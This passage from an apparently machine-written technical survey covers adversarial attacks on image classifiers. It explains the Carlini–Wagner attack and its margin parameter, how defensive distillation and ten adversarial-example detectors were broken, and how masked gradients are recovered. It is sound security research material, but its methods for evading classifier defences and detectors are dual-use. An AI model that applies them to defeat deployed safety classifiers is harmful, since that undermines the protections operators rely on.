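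The softmax difference f2 has a floor, so it doesn't overshoot, but it is nearly flat at the start, which is consistent with its many failures. More surprisingly, f5 matched f6 even though it also uses softmax values. Its logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax. When A is far ahead, the negative logarithm of B's softmax value is almost exactly A's logit margin over B, so f5 is close to a logit difference until the image nears the boundary.

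This account fits untargeted attacks better than targeted ones. The cross-entropy of a target label is steep while the target's logit is far below the largest, much like f5, and flattens only as the target overtakes the other labels. It never becomes completely flat, so the result depends on c even after the attack succeeds. On the rescaled network, the attack stops exactly at the boundary with c = 0.02, but continues to a change of about 0.30 with c = 1. This problem is smaller than the untargeted version's and may not explain the whole difference between 4.35 and 3.47.

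### Valid pixels, local minima and rounding

Every pixel value must also stay between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to enforce this. The first, projected gradient descent, clips any out-of-range values after each step. This interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because the clipping changes the image in a way the optimiser doesn't account for. The second, clipped gradient descent, lets the variable leave the range and clips only the copy that enters the network. If a variable drifts to 1.3, the network receives 1, and a small change to the variable doesn't alter that, so the gradient is zero and the variable can get stuck.

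The third way, which they adopted, replaces each pixel value with a new variable w:

x'_i = ½ · (tanh(w_i) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so x'_i lies between 0 and 1 for every w_i, and the optimiser can search over w without constraints. In the small network, x2 = 0.4 corresponds to w = −0.20, and the boundary at x2 = 0.2 corresponds to w = −0.69. A black pixel would need w to be minus infinity, so a program has to start such pixels slightly above 0.

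The choice among tanh, clipping and projection matters less than the choice of objective. For f6 in the 2016 comparison, the mean distances were 1.11 with tanh, 1.16 with clipping and 1.27 with projection. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, generalised the attack by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm). With the tanh substitution, changing the weight of that penalty hardly affected the results, so they switched to a different solver.

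To minimise over w, Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that keeps running averages of past gradients and gives every variable its own step size. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but Adam reached them nearly ten times faster. Adam usually came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 steps, but they ran it for 10,000.

Gradient descent can still get stuck in a local minimum, where every small step makes the result worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. The L2 attack therefore also starts from several random points in a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, since there is no reason to look farther away. In the 2016 version, these extra starting points reduced the distortion by 12% on average.

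The last step converts the result to an image file, which stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Rounding can undo an attack that has only just succeeded. On this scale, the small network's image is (153, 102) and the boundary is at x2 = 51. If the optimiser stops at x2 = 0.199, or level 50.7, B has a narrow lead, but rounding moves x2 back to 51, where the labels tie. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time by whole levels, which here would lower x2 to 50.

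Earlier work had mostly ignored rounding. It rarely matters for a sign step of 0.1, which moves each value by about 25 levels, but it matters for attacks that change values by around one level. Carlini and Wagner report their success rates for rounded images.

### Kappa: winning by a margin

The finished attack uses the objective

f(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x')_i − Z(x')_t, −κ )

The inner expression is the largest non-target logit minus the target's logit. It is positive when the target's logit is smaller, zero when the two are equal, and negative when the target's logit is larger. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, so increasing the target's margin beyond κ does not reduce f further. With κ = 0, this is f6 rewritten for a chosen target. For an untargeted attack, the inner expression becomes the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit.

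On the small network, lowering x2 by ε leaves A with a margin of 0.4 − 2ε, so the image reaches the boundary at ε = 0.2. With κ = 0.2, B must lead by 0.2, which requires ε = 0.3. The attack also needs a c of at least 0.3 instead of 0.2. With c = 0.25, it would stop when B led by only 0.1. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents another collection of attack code, counts an attack as successful only if it reaches the full margin. An attack with κ = 0.5 must fail because B's lead never exceeds 0.4 in the square of possible images.

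An adversarial example made with κ = 0 lies at the decision boundary, and Wiyatno and colleagues note that any slight further change may restore the original label. Carlini and Wagner accepted this in their main measurements because they wanted the smallest change. A higher κ produces a larger change, but the example stays misclassified under more disturbance. They later used higher values to make examples transfer between networks.

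κ is a difference between logits, so its effect depends on their scale, although papers and code often call it the confidence parameter and Chen and colleagues relate it to the softmax formula. In the small network, κ = 0.2 gives B a confidence of 55%. In the version with logits 20 times larger, κ = 0.2 requires a change of only 0.205, which puts the image barely past the boundary. To get the same image as before, the attacker would have to set κ = 4, and B's confidence would be 98%. The value of κ is therefore a poor guide to how far an example lies beyond the boundary unless the size of the network's logits is also known.

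### The L0 and L∞ versions

The squared L2 distance is smooth, so gradient descent handles it well. The L0 norm counts only how many pixels have changed, and a pixel changed by 0.3 counts the same as one changed by 0.299. The norm's gradient therefore doesn't show which pixels to restore.

Carlini and Wagner get round this by running the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels. At first the attack may change every pixel. After each success, they estimate how much each pixel's change helped lower f by multiplying the size of the change by the gradient of f at that pixel. They reset the pixel that contributed least to its original value, freeze it there, and run the attack again on the rest. When the attack fails, they keep the last successful image.

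For the small network, the first L2 attack lowers x2 by 0.2 and leaves x1 unchanged. The contribution of x1 is zero, so the attack freezes it, and a second run that changes only x2 succeeds as before. Freezing x2 as well would leave no pixels to change, so the result is a one-pixel attack.

JSMA, the earlier L0 attack, starts with no altered pixels and adds them, so it has to guess which ones will be useful. The shrinking method starts from a complete adversarial example, so it can measure what each pixel contributes. That measurement needs the gradient. When Carlini and Wagner instead froze the pixel with the smallest change, ignoring the gradient, the final L0 distance was 1.5 times as high. To save time, each run of the shrinking method starts from the previous solution.

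The L∞ norm has a different fault, which is that it penalises only the largest change to any pixel. If one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, a gradient step reduces the first change and may increase the second. The next step can then do the reverse, and the search can swing back and forth without progress.

The L∞ attack replaces the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

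minimise c · f(x + δ) + the sum, over all pixel values, of the amount by which the change exceeds τ

The attack now reduces all the large changes together. The threshold τ starts at 1, and whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and tries again. On the small network, it can continue until τ is about 0.206. The next threshold, 0.185, is too small for any change in x2 to reach the boundary, so the attack stops. On ImageNet, where the changes are about 0.004, τ needs about 50 reductions to get that low.

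Both attacks also choose c more simply than the L2 attack does. They start from a small value (0.0001 in Wiyatno and colleagues' account) and double it until the attack succeeds.

### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, using their own networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the pretrained Inception v3 for ImageNet. The table gives the mean distance for randomly chosen target labels. Where an attack sometimes failed, its success rate is in brackets and the mean covers only the successes.

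| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | JSMA, using logits | 56 | 58 | fails |
| L0 | JSMA, using softmax values | 45 | 110 | fails |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞ | Single sign step | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| L∞ | Iterative sign method | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

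The new attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms. Their advantage was largest in L0, where they altered about a third as many pixels as the better version of JSMA on MNIST and less than a quarter as many on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the L0 attack altered 410 pixels, less than half a percent of the picture.

Some wrong labels were much harder to reach than others. On CIFAR-10, the mean L2 distance was 0.17 for the easiest target of each image and 0.51 for the hardest. On ImageNet, the L0 attack changed 48 pixels on average when any wrong label was acceptable, and 5,200 for the hardest of 100 random targets.

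In L∞, Carlini and Wagner's attack improved only slightly on the iterative sign method. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, it needed a larger mean change (0.0092) than the iterative sign method (0.0078), although Carlini and Wagner say in their abstract that their attacks are "never worse" than earlier ones. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the single sign step, the iterative method and the new attack all needed a mean change of 0.004.

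A change of 0.004 is about one level out of 255. Carlini and Wagner report that they could give an ImageNet picture any label they wanted by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change nobody could see. Their averages support this most clearly for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, the mean change was 0.006 (about one and a half levels) for a random target and 0.01 (about two and a half levels) for the hardest of the 100 targets, so many of these examples must have needed more than the lowest bit.

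They also used the attacks to make "digits" from a blank image, and none of the results was recognisable. Papernot and colleagues had tried this with JSMA, a weaker attack, starting from a black square. For the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5, a person could recognise the intended digit, which might have suggested that the network had learned something like the shapes people see. The network labelled the black square 1 without any change, and it labelled an all-white square 8.

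DeepFool was the main rival in L2. It is untargeted, so the fair comparison is with the closest result over all targets:

| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner, original test | DeepFool, original test | Carlini–Wagner, 2018 test | DeepFool, 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.40 | 1.97 (75% success) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.38 (98.5% success) |

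The 2018 figures come from Rony and colleagues, who used the same network designs for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and an Inception v3 for ImageNet, but ran the untargeted form of the Carlini–Wagner attack and a different implementation of DeepFool. The difference on MNIST remained, but Carlini–Wagner's fivefold advantage on CIFAR-10 shrank to about 15%. On ImageNet, DeepFool found closer adversarial examples on average, though it failed on a few images. The original comparison therefore probably exaggerated DeepFool's weakness.

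### The cost in running time

Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than the iterative sign method. The L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than an optimised JSMA. They gave no exact times because they had written only some of the programs to run hundreds of attacks at once. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for someone who wants to fool a classifier once.

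The attack's running time makes it hard to test a large network on many images, and harder still to train on adversarial examples, which requires new ones at every step. Rony and colleagues timed the L2 attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 steps for each. For 1,000 images, it took 14 minutes on MNIST, 30 minutes on CIFAR-10 and over 35 hours on ImageNet. The attack was less effective when they limited it to 100 steps and a single c. The mean distance on ImageNet doubled, from 0.47 to 0.99, and the success rate for the hardest targets on MNIST fell from 100% to 31.7%.

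Their own attack removes c. At each step it takes the gradient of the cross-entropy, rescales it to a fixed length and moves the image in that direction. It then puts the image back at a set L2 distance from the original. If the image was adversarial before the step, the attack reduces that distance by 5%, and if not, it increases it by 5%. With 100 steps, the attack took less than 10 minutes on the 1,000 ImageNet images and found a mean distance of 0.38, though it failed on 0.4% of them. On MNIST it came within 5% of the Carlini–Wagner distance, with 100 gradient computations instead of about 54,000.

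This success also clarifies what was wrong with cross-entropy. Rescaling the gradient keeps only its direction, and the direction was good enough. The problem was weighing the loss against a distance when the loss's steepness varied so widely. Rescaling the gradient and using a logit difference both avoid this problem.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the network per image. A score of 100% means an attack always matched the closest adversarial example that any of the attacks found. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Rony and colleagues' attack scored 98%. Five implementations of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack scored 96%, 95.8%, 95.5%, 84.8% and 65.3%, so the choice of software library made more difference than the choice between the two algorithms. The weakest of the five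 used only about 400 of its 2,000 passes.

The limit disadvantages an attack that its inventors ran for up to 200,000 steps per image, but the L2 version still did well under it. The L∞ version did poorly, scoring as low as 62.5% on average over five CIFAR-10 networks, four of them with defences, and ranking among the five worst L∞ attacks. The logit difference has remained in use more than the rest of the design. Cinà and colleagues list it, along with a rescaled version, among the three losses that most current attacks use.

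## 2016–2017: the break of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner used defensive distillation as the main test of their attacks because it was then one of the few defences that seemed to work. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) had used it to cut the success rate of their own attack, JSMA, from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST. The defence made the logits so large that the gradients JSMA follows became too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits directly and found an adversarial example for every image.

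### Soft labels and temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress a network. Engineers trained a large network, recorded its softmax values for every training image, and trained a smaller network to reproduce them. These values, called soft labels, hold more information than ordinary labels. An ordinary label records only that a digit is a 7, but a soft label of 60% for 7 and 40% for 1 also records that this 7 resembles a 1. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size because they wanted robustness, not compression. They expected soft labels to stop the second network from fitting the training images too tightly, so that its outputs would change more gradually near those images.

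The method also divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax:

softmax(Z / T)_A = exp(Z_A / T) / (exp(Z_A / T) + exp(Z_B / T))

A high temperature brings the softmax values closer together. In the two-pixel network, logits of 1.0 and 0.6 give label A a confidence of 60% at T = 1 but only 50.1% at T = 100.

Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels at a high temperature such as 100.
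2. Run the teacher on the training images at the same temperature, and record its softmax values as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

To reach a confidence of 60%, the small network needs a margin of 40 at T = 100, compared with 0.4 at T = 1, so training at T = 100 makes its logits about a hundred times larger. They stay that large when T returns to 1, and the confidence in A comes within 4 × 10^−18 of 100%. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits (their L1 norm) added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a network distilled at T = 100.

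### Why the results were persuasive

Papernot and colleagues ran 900 attacks on each network, trying to give each of 100 test images all nine wrong labels. They stopped an attack once it had altered 112 input values, a seventh of an MNIST digit. The success rate fell steadily as they raised the training temperature:

| Training temperature | JSMA success, MNIST | JSMA success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
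| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100, only four of the 900 attacks on MNIST succeeded. The defence had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose slightly on CIFAR-10. The defence did not change the network's design or slow the network down in use.

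Distillation also shrank the gradients that the attacker relied on. After distillation at T = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10^−40 for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported results for a second attack, the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.3, this attack fooled an ordinary MNIST network 88.03% of the time and a network distilled at T = 100 less than 1.5% of the time.

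In the original paper, Papernot and colleagues doubted that attackers could adapt to the defence. They reasoned that existing attacks were already designed to be close to optimal for any network, and they couldn't see how knowing about it would help.

They proved only that raising T shrinks the derivatives of the softmax values if the logits stay fixed. Training changes the logits, and step 4 removes the high temperature. They suggested that the lower sensitivity would remain "encoded in the weights", and acknowledged that this needed further analysis. The robustness they measured on MNIST rose from 1.55% to 14.08% of input values, but these figures count the values JSMA had to change. They are therefore upper bounds on the smallest change needed, and can be very loose when the attack has been disabled.

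Later work suggests that the soft labels contributed little and that the change of temperature was enough by itself. Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, left out the teacher, trained one network on ordinary labels at a high temperature T, and then set T to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network was about as accurate and as resistant to attack as one trained with full defensive distillation.

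### Which gradients vanish

Multiplying the small network's logits by 100 reproduces the effect. At (0.6, 0.4) the logits become 100 and 60, so A's margin M is 40. With two labels, the cross-entropy for A is log(1 + exp(−M)). Its slope with respect to M is P_A − 1, where P_A is A's softmax value. At M = 40, the slope is about −4 × 10^−18 in exact arithmetic.

Neural network programs usually store each value as a 32-bit number, and just below 1 these numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart. The computer therefore rounds P_A to exactly 1 and the slope to 0. Multiplying the slope by the margin's gradient, (0, 200), gives (0, 0), so an untargeted attack has no direction to follow. The decision boundary hasn't moved, so lowering x2 by 0.2 still makes the labels tie, now at 80 each.

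A program that handles the two logits separately still gets a tiny nonzero slope, because the part that comes from B's logit is P_B, about 4 × 10^−18, which a 32-bit number can represent. Once the margin exceeds about 104, P_B also rounds to 0.

Other objectives don't vanish. The table gives the exact size of each objective's slope as x2 changes.

| Objective | Size of slope at (0.6, 0.4) | Attacks that use it |
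|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy of the correct label A | 8.5 × 10^−16 | Untargeted sign methods |
| Softmax value of B | 8.5 × 10^−16 | JSMA, as run against distillation |
| Cross-entropy of the target B | 200 | L-BFGS, targeted sign methods |
| Difference between the logits | 200 | Carlini–Wagner |
| Cross-entropy of A, with logits first divided by 100 | 0.8 | Repaired versions of older attacks |

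The target's cross-entropy stays steep because its logarithm undoes the exponential in the softmax.

Katzir and Elovici proved in general that as the correct label's softmax value approaches 1, the slope of the untargeted loss goes to 0, while the slope of the targeted loss with respect to the target label's logit goes to −1. This follows because the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to a logit is that label's softmax value, minus 1 if the loss is for that label. The result grew out of an experiment in which they trained a network to separate two digits and distilled it at T = 30. With only two labels, any difference between targeted and untargeted attacks had to come from the loss. Untargeted sign attacks mostly failed and targeted ones succeeded, so a simple attack that predated Carlini and Wagner's could get past the defence.

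This conflicts with Carlini and Wagner's account, in which every earlier attack failed, including L-BFGS, which uses the target's cross-entropy. Rounding is a likely reason. Carlini and Wagner report that the wrong labels' softmax values were usually so small that the computer stored them as 0, and the logarithm of 0 is useless to an optimiser. Computing the logarithm directly from the logits avoids this. The logits in Katzir and Elovici's network had also grown only about 15-fold, compared with more than 80-fold in Carlini and Wagner's.

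Katzir and Elovici conclude from the same formula that nobody can block targeted attacks without making the network unable to learn, since training relies on the same gradients. That doesn't follow, because training requires the loss to change with the weights, while an attack requires it to change with the image. A steep loss at the logits also gives the attacker only a direction, and the decision boundary can still be far away if the logits change slowly as the pixels change.

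JSMA failed against distillation for two different reasons, depending on the version. Papernot and colleagues had described the attack with logits but confirmed to Carlini and Wagner that they used softmax values when they tested distillation. The derivatives of those values vanish for every label. The version with logits avoids this problem but also failed. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the equal weight it gives all labels, which can make it reject a useful pixel because the logit of a very unlikely label changes. They say that larger logits make this worse. But multiplying every logit by the same number would leave JSMA's choice of pixels unchanged, so their explanation works only if distillation also altered the logits relative to one another.

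Dividing the logits by T should restore the gradient that the single sign step uses, but the defence still held against this attack. Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why.

### The two breaks of 2016

Carlini and Wagner (2016) were the first to break defensive distillation, in July 2016, eight months after the defence was published. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which brought the gradients back to a usable size. They also scored each pixel by the difference between its effect on the target label and its effect on the other labels, rather than by the product of the two, and found they no longer needed to search over pairs of pixels.

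On an MNIST network distilled at T = 100, the repaired attack reached the chosen label for 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86% and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. They advise anyone whose attack fails against a new defence to find out why, since the cause may be superficial.

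The second break used the logit-difference attacks described in the previous section, which needed no changes because they do not use the softmax. Carlini and Wagner retrained the defence at T = 100 on both datasets, and the attacks succeeded on every image in all three norms. The table gives the mean distance for randomly chosen targets.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
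|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation added "almost no value" is a little harsh, since the mean L2 distance rose by a quarter on MNIST and by about 80% on CIFAR-10, where the L∞ distance rose by a similar proportion. The gain was still small in practice. An L2 change of 0.60, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, shifts each value by less than three of its 255 brightness steps. These distances are also upper bounds, so part of the rise may be because the attack worked less well on inflated logits.

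If high temperature really protected the network, the distance should grow with T. Carlini and Wagner tested this by training MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell sharply as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the mean distance found by the L2 attack showed no trend (its correlation with temperature was −0.05). Temperature therefore didn't cause the modest rise in distance on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner didn't report the same test for CIFAR-10, where the rise was larger.

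### High-confidence examples as a second test

A defence might block gradients so thoroughly that even a logit-difference attack fails. Carlini and Wagner therefore proposed a test that doesn't use the defended network's gradients. The attacker makes adversarial examples on an ordinary network and checks whether they transfer to the defended one.

Examples made with κ = 0 work poorly for this because they lie on the first network's boundary. Suppose a second two-pixel network is identical to the first, except that it adds 0.3 to B's logit instead of 0.4. Its boundary is at x2 = 0.15 instead of 0.2. An attack on the first network with κ = 0 stops at x2 = 0.2, and the second network still labels that image A. With κ = 0.2, the attack continues to x2 = 0.1, and both networks label the result B. Carlini and Wagner call such images high-confidence adversarial examples. Inflating the second network's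 logits doesn't protect it here, because that doesn't move its boundary.

They first measured transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the training images. The success rate rose roughly linearly with κ and was close to 100% from κ = 20 onward. When the second network was distilled at T = 100, transfer also reached 100%, but only at κ = 40.

κ is a margin on the ordinary network that the attacker uses to make the examples, so the distilled network's larger logits don't explain the higher figure. The attacker had to push the images further past the ordinary network's boundary before they crossed the distilled network's. This fits the slightly larger distances in the direct attack, although Carlini and Wagner offer no explanation.

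Two later papers repeated the test on MNIST with the same temperature. Chen and colleagues confirmed that examples made with κ = 0 rarely transfer, and found that the success rate can also fall when κ is too large, because the optimiser may not reach the required margin. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) used 9,000 examples for each value of κ and reported that transfer to random targets peaked at nearly 98% with κ = 50.

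Transfer doesn't require κ, or even access to an ordinary network trained on the same data. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), a team that included Papernot and McDaniel submitted images to a distilled MNIST network, trained a substitute on the labels it returned, and made adversarial examples with a single sign step computed on the substitute. These examples fooled the distilled networks at all three temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100), although sign steps computed on the distilled networks themselves had failed.

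### The defence's inventors respond

Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that both transfer and optimisation attacks could evade their defence. They attributed this to gradient masking, in which a defence destroys the gradients that attacks rely on without reducing the network's errors. Other defences turned out to have the same flaw.

They proposed a replacement that keeps T at 1 throughout. It runs the first network 20 times on each training image, randomly switching off some units each time, and measures how much the logits vary. The second network learns an extra "outlier" label, and the more the logits vary for an image, the more of its soft label goes to "outlier". The network is meant to reject a suspicious image instead of misclassifying it.

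On MNIST, the new version correctly classified or rejected a large share of sign-step and JSMA examples with an L2 change below 4. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 98.41% to 97.28%. Examples made on substitute networks were about as effective as those made directly on the defended network, which is evidence against masking. The Carlini–Wagner attack still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary. They relied on experiments because, in their view, proving robustness for deep networks was not yet feasible.

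### Detecting examples by their logits

High-confidence adversarial examples have a possible weakness. Once the target's softmax value rounds to 1, further optimisation no longer changes the confidence, but the logits keep growing. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) showed this in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* with a photograph of an arctic fox. They made three altered versions that an ImageNet classifier labelled "radio" with a confidence of 1, though their logits differed greatly. In a test on 1,000 examples, with κ = 40 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, the confidence reached 100% after a few steps, while the top logit kept rising for the rest of the 100 steps.

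The proposed detector flags any image whose top logit is higher than a genuine image would produce. For each label, it sets the threshold at the 75th percentile of the logits of correctly classified training images, plus k times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. With k = 3, it wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images across five combinations of dataset and network. Values of k between 2.2 and 4.9 were enough to avoid false alarms on the images tested. Computing the thresholds takes only one pass over the training set.

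Ozbulak and colleagues report that the method's coverage is 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10, and 75% to 89% on ImageNet. For each label, they took the highest logit that any of their adversarial examples reached, and calculated how much of the range from zero to that logit lies above the threshold. One of the paper's captions wrongly describes the coverage figures as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected. If one example in 500 reached ten times the threshold and the other 499 stayed below it, the coverage would be 90%, but the detector would catch only 0.2% of the examples.

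An attacker can easily avoid the detector by lowering κ. Suppose the detector's threshold for label B of the original small network is a logit of 0.95. With κ = 0.4, the attack has to lower x2 to 0, where B's logit is 1.0, so the detector flags the image. With κ = 0.2, B's logit is 0.9, and with κ = 0 it is 0.8, so both images pass. They are also closer to the original image. On larger networks too, an attack with κ = 0 gains nothing from raising the target's logit further once it is the highest.

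Ozbulak and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows about the detector can cap the logit. They consider it unfair to the defender to assume this knowledge, and they recommend the method only as a first check that needs little computation, before stronger defences. But an attacker may evade the detector without knowing about it, since Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main attacks.

The detector could matter more against attackers who can't see the network's weights, because they need a high κ for their examples to transfer. But κ controls the margin on the attacker's own network, while the detector checks the logits of the defended one, where an example made with κ = 40 may be only slightly past the boundary and have an unremarkable logit. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked with full access to the network, so their results don't show how many transferred examples the threshold would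 catch.

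## 2017–2018: defences that failed and one that held

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them, two years before Ozbulak and colleagues proposed their logit threshold. Detection works only if adversarial examples share some property that natural images lack. It had looked easier than correct classification because a detector only has to reject adversarial images, not label them correctly.

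### Ten detectors

The detectors looked for that property in several places:

- Three trained a neural network to recognise adversarial examples. One of these added an extra "adversarial" label to the classifier itself, and the other two used a separate network that read either the image or the classifier's inner layers.
- Three used principal component analysis, which rewrites data as a sum of standard patterns, ordered by how much the training data vary along each. The hope was that adversarial changes depend on minor patterns that natural images hardly use.
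- Two used statistical tests. One compared whole sets of images, and the other, kernel density estimation, measured how close an image's values in the last hidden layer were to those of training images with the same label.
- Two checked whether the label was stable, either when the network randomly switched off some of its units (dropout) or when a filter blurred the image.

Carlini and Wagner considered three levels of attacker knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the weights of both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the kind of detector and how the defender trained it, but has to train a copy on different data.

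Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even against a zero-knowledge attacker. The network that used the classifier's inner layers as input detected 99% of examples from the sign method and JSMA. Against the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, it detected 81% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. The test on sets of images could not distinguish 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from natural ones.

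Principal component analysis separated adversarial MNIST digits from natural ones, but only because the border pixels of a natural digit are nearly always exactly 0 and the attack had made them slightly positive. On CIFAR-10, it found no detectable difference between adversarial and natural images.

### Adding the detector to the attack

A perfect-knowledge attacker has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same image. Suppose the classifier has N labels with logits Z, and the detector's output D is positive when it flags an image. Carlini and Wagner combined the two into one network with an extra logit:

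Z_(N+1) = (1 + D) · max over i of Z_i

If D is positive, the extra logit is the largest and the combined network's label is "adversarial"; otherwise the network gives the classifier's own label. This assumes that the largest ordinary logit is positive. The attacker can run the usual logit-difference attack on the combined network, and any adversarial example it finds also evades the detector. The extra logit varies on about the same scale as the others, so the attack can still find a suitable constant c.

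For the two-pixel network, suppose a detector flags any image in which x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.35, so that D = x1 − x2 − 0.35. The original image (0.6, 0.4) passes. The ordinary attack ends just past (0.6, 0.2), where the difference is 0.4, so the detector flags it. The extended attack also lowers x1 and ends just past (0.55, 0.2), where the network classifies the image as B and the detector does not flag it. The L2 distance rises only from 0.200 to 0.206.

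The increases on real networks were larger, but most were still modest:

| Detector | Dataset | Flagged, zero-knowledge attack | Mean L2 distance, no detector | Mean L2 distance, perfect-knowledge attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra label | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network, reads the image | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network, reads inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
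| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

Evading detection by kernel density estimation required a different loss, which penalised any image that looked less typical than the median training image. On MNIST, this attack raised the mean distance from the original images to 3.81, where people begin to notice the changes. On CIFAR-10, the detector was useless because it rated 80% of the adversarial examples as more typical than the originals. Blurring gave no added protection against an attacker with perfect knowledge, because averaging neighbouring pixels is equivalent to adding one more layer of weighted sums to the network.

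The dropout detector runs the network about 30 times with different units switched off and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first added this variation to the combined network as an extra logit, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial images, enough to look fairly secure. The variation was computed from softmax values, so its steepness changed too much for any single c to work, the same problem that had held back earlier attacks on ordinary networks. They then fixed several random choices of units and averaged the logit-difference loss over the resulting networks. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

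Attackers could fool the extra-label defence without access to the defender's weights. Carlini and Wagner trained two copies of the defence on separate halves of the data, then used adversarial examples built against one copy to fool the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time at a mean distance of 5.3 from the original images, compared with 5.1 for undefended networks.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (2017) tested ten detection methods and concluded that no known property separates adversarial examples from natural images. Dropout was the only method the paper did not consider completely broken, because it raised the distance between an original CIFAR-10 image and its adversarial version about fivefold, to 1.1, though the changes were still imperceptible.

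### Masked gradients and how to recover them

Defensive distillation had masked gradients by making them round to zero, and many of the defences that followed had a similar flaw. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) also counts gradients as masked if they are too noisy or point the wrong way. Masking can cause errors even in methods that don't run an attack, such as CLEVER, which estimates the robust distance from sampled gradients.

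In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. They distinguished three causes of masking and developed an attack technique to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence includes an operation with no useful slope. Suppose the two-pixel network first rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change to x2 now has no effect on the logits, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can still round the pixels when computing the logits, but treat rounding as leaving them unchanged when computing the gradient. This restores the margin's gradient of (0, 2). The attacker keeps lowering x2 until it is just below 0.15, where it rounds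 to 0.1 and B wins by 0.9 to 0.7. The defence had seemed to stop gradient attacks entirely, but it only increased the distance to the boundary from 0.2 to 0.25.

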